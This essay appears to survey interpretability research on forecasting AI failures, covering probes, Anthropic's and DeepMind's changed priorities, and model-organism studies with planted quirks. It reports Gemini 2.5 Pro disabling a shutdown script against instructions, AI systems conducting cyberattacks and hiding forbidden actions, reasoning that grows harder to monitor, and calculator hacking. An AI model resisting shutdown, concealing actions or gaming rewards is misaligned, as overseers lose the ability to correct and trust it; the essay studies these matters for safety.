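According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team predicted that a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. This is evidence against the popular idea that more interpretable probes generalize better. It doesn't refute the causal view, because a feature can have a clear meaning and still play no part in the behavior. Li and colleagues' bracket models are better evidence for the predictive side, because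 some of the attention heads that could be used to identify models following a rule were interfering with that rule.

Both sides could be partly right. A forecaster can use a sign that isn't a cause, but needs some idea of why it works to know when to stop trusting it. For example, a barometer's reading falls before many storms, but it also falls when someone carries the barometer up a mountain. A person who knows only the correlation will then expect a storm, a mistake they could avoid by knowing that air pressure drops with height. Before Luo and colleagues tested their harmfulness score, nobody understood it well enough to know when to distrust it, and it ranked the attacks backwards.

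Finding a cause may not be enough to predict failures either. Kirch and colleagues could strongly change a model's compliance by steering it with their probes, but the probes were poor at predicting which unfamiliar attacks would succeed. An attack might work through another cause that the forecaster isn't measuring.

A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post adds that using a sign to shape or select models creates pressure for models in which the sign no longer reveals the problem. The commenter thinks a fuller understanding might hold up better under this pressure, though nobody has tested that at the scale that matters.

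Researchers disagree largely about how often real shifts separate a sign from the cause behind it. They could test this by forecasting refusal across dozens of shifts with both ordinary probes and causal measurements. They should choose the shifts without looking at either, because an input that makes a known sign misleading is easy to construct. If the probes did as well as the causal measurements, the work of finding causes would be hard to justify, at least for forecasting. People who prefer simple probes should reconsider if the probes failed on many shifts where the causal measurements worked.

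### How much of the model must a forecaster understand?

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post from May 2025, he explains why he gave up both beliefs. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could easily fake good behavior, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda thinks this argument holds behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either, since the best interpretability tools also make errors.

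He doubts that any current approach could make people highly confident about an AI much smarter than they are. He suggests that "highly reliable" could roughly mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. He admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

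A forecast can be useful without meeting this very high standard. A developer deciding which languages to add to safety training would benefit from forecasts that were right four times out of five.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team describes even near-complete reverse engineering as "far out of reach" but doesn't rule it out. One obstacle is that sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations with a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate one part, so an important part can look unimportant.

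The team's main example of what partial understanding can do is an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The best method used a direction built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The researchers didn't need to fully understand how the model recognizes a test. The experiment is a good example of a useful intervention, but it did not confirm a forecast.

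In another of the team's examples, simple methods were enough, and the researchers did not need to examine activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro learned, while solving math problems, that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

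*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal. It concedes that fully understanding a network might be impossible, but argues that researchers are getting closer. In 2022, their explanation of one simple behavior involved more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. A newer method explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The post acknowledges that this comparison is a little unfair, because the newer method trains special models that are easier to interpret. It says that the strictest available measures of an explanation still give every technique a score of zero. Its author takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress.

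One commenter thinks full understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Taking questions one at a time doesn't solve this, because to answer even one with certainty, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, but predicting a particular failure requires much less understanding. Gurnee and colleagues understood a small part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was enough to predict that "@@" would disrupt its line count, but not to show that nothing else would. Similarly, a partial account might reveal where refusal is likely to fail, but it couldn't show that refusal will hold everywhere else. Some of the disagreement about completeness probably arises because some researchers want a guarantee and others want to predict particular failures.

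A pragmatist should reconsider if someone explained a small model almost completely and used the explanation to predict failures that no one had found by probing, prompting or reading outputs. Anyone who expects partial methods to fail without warning should reconsider if forecasts based on those methods stay correct through several generations of models.

### What Anthropic's change of plan concedes

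Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from full explanation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to break networks into understandable components and describe how these work together to produce behavior. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

According to the update, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce and is no longer the team's main focus. Translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

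The update does not say that full explanation is impossible, or that a model's internals are useless for prediction. One stated reason for the change is that Anthropic needs to anticipate how its training will affect future models' alignment. The team is also still doing basic research on how models think and generalize.

Much of the argument is about a growing need for interpretability. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models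 were "thinking".

Monitoring detects misbehavior as it happens, and investigation explains it afterwards. Both are valuable, but the team could succeed at them and still be unable to predict where safety training will fail next.

The change also doesn't directly contradict Amodei, because his 2027 goal of detecting most problems might not require a complete account of mechanisms. But 2027 is only weeks away, and tools that can't yet serve as the primary defense are some distance from that goal.

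### Cake, Italian food and submarines

To check whether an interpretability tool works, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so that they can compare the tool's findings with the right answer. They usually make one by training an ordinary model to behave in some chosen way, and they call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

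*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that its tool helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues tested a tool of this type on behavior nobody had planted, and it didn't help. The two tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that planted faults are easier to read, but a more controlled experiment gives reason to suspect that they are.

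In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks. Some models presented false claims about baking cakes as true, some favored Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for signs of each quirk with four tools, including activation oracles and steering.

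Even among models with the same quirk, how well the tools worked depended heavily on the training method, the training data and the original model, which suggests that a model's behavior alone does not determine how easy it is to interpret. Most methods that made one quirk easy to read did not reliably do so for the others. Models were often among the hardest to interpret when the researchers had mixed the quirk into normal preference training, which is probably closer to how a real fault would develop.

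The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, a process called distillation. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the originals. This may be because the usual training data is written in an unnatural style and the tools partly detect that style. A model trained on another model's ordinary-sounding replies wouldn't pick it up. Mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect, although researchers had expected it to make quirks harder to find.

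The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. An auditor of a frontier model may not have such a version. These models also had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, so the results may not apply to large models with dangerous faults.

This problem affects some of the evidence about prediction more than the rest. If a customer fine-tunes a model on insecure code and it becomes misaligned, the altered model is the one people need to understand. Studies of emergent misalignment therefore describe a real failure, even though researchers caused it on purpose. The problem is greater when a planted habit stands in for a fault that develops by itself, as in Hua and colleagues' test of whether steering reveals how a model behaves outside tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that model organisms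 are valuable because the right answer is known, but warns that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalize.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, including by distillation. A more direct check would start with a fault that nobody planted, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. OpenAI could train the same habit into an earlier model by several methods and compare how well each tool detects the planted and natural versions. Critics of model organisms would have less to worry about if the same tools did best on both, but if the rankings differed, success on planted faults would be weak evidence that a tool could find a real one before release.
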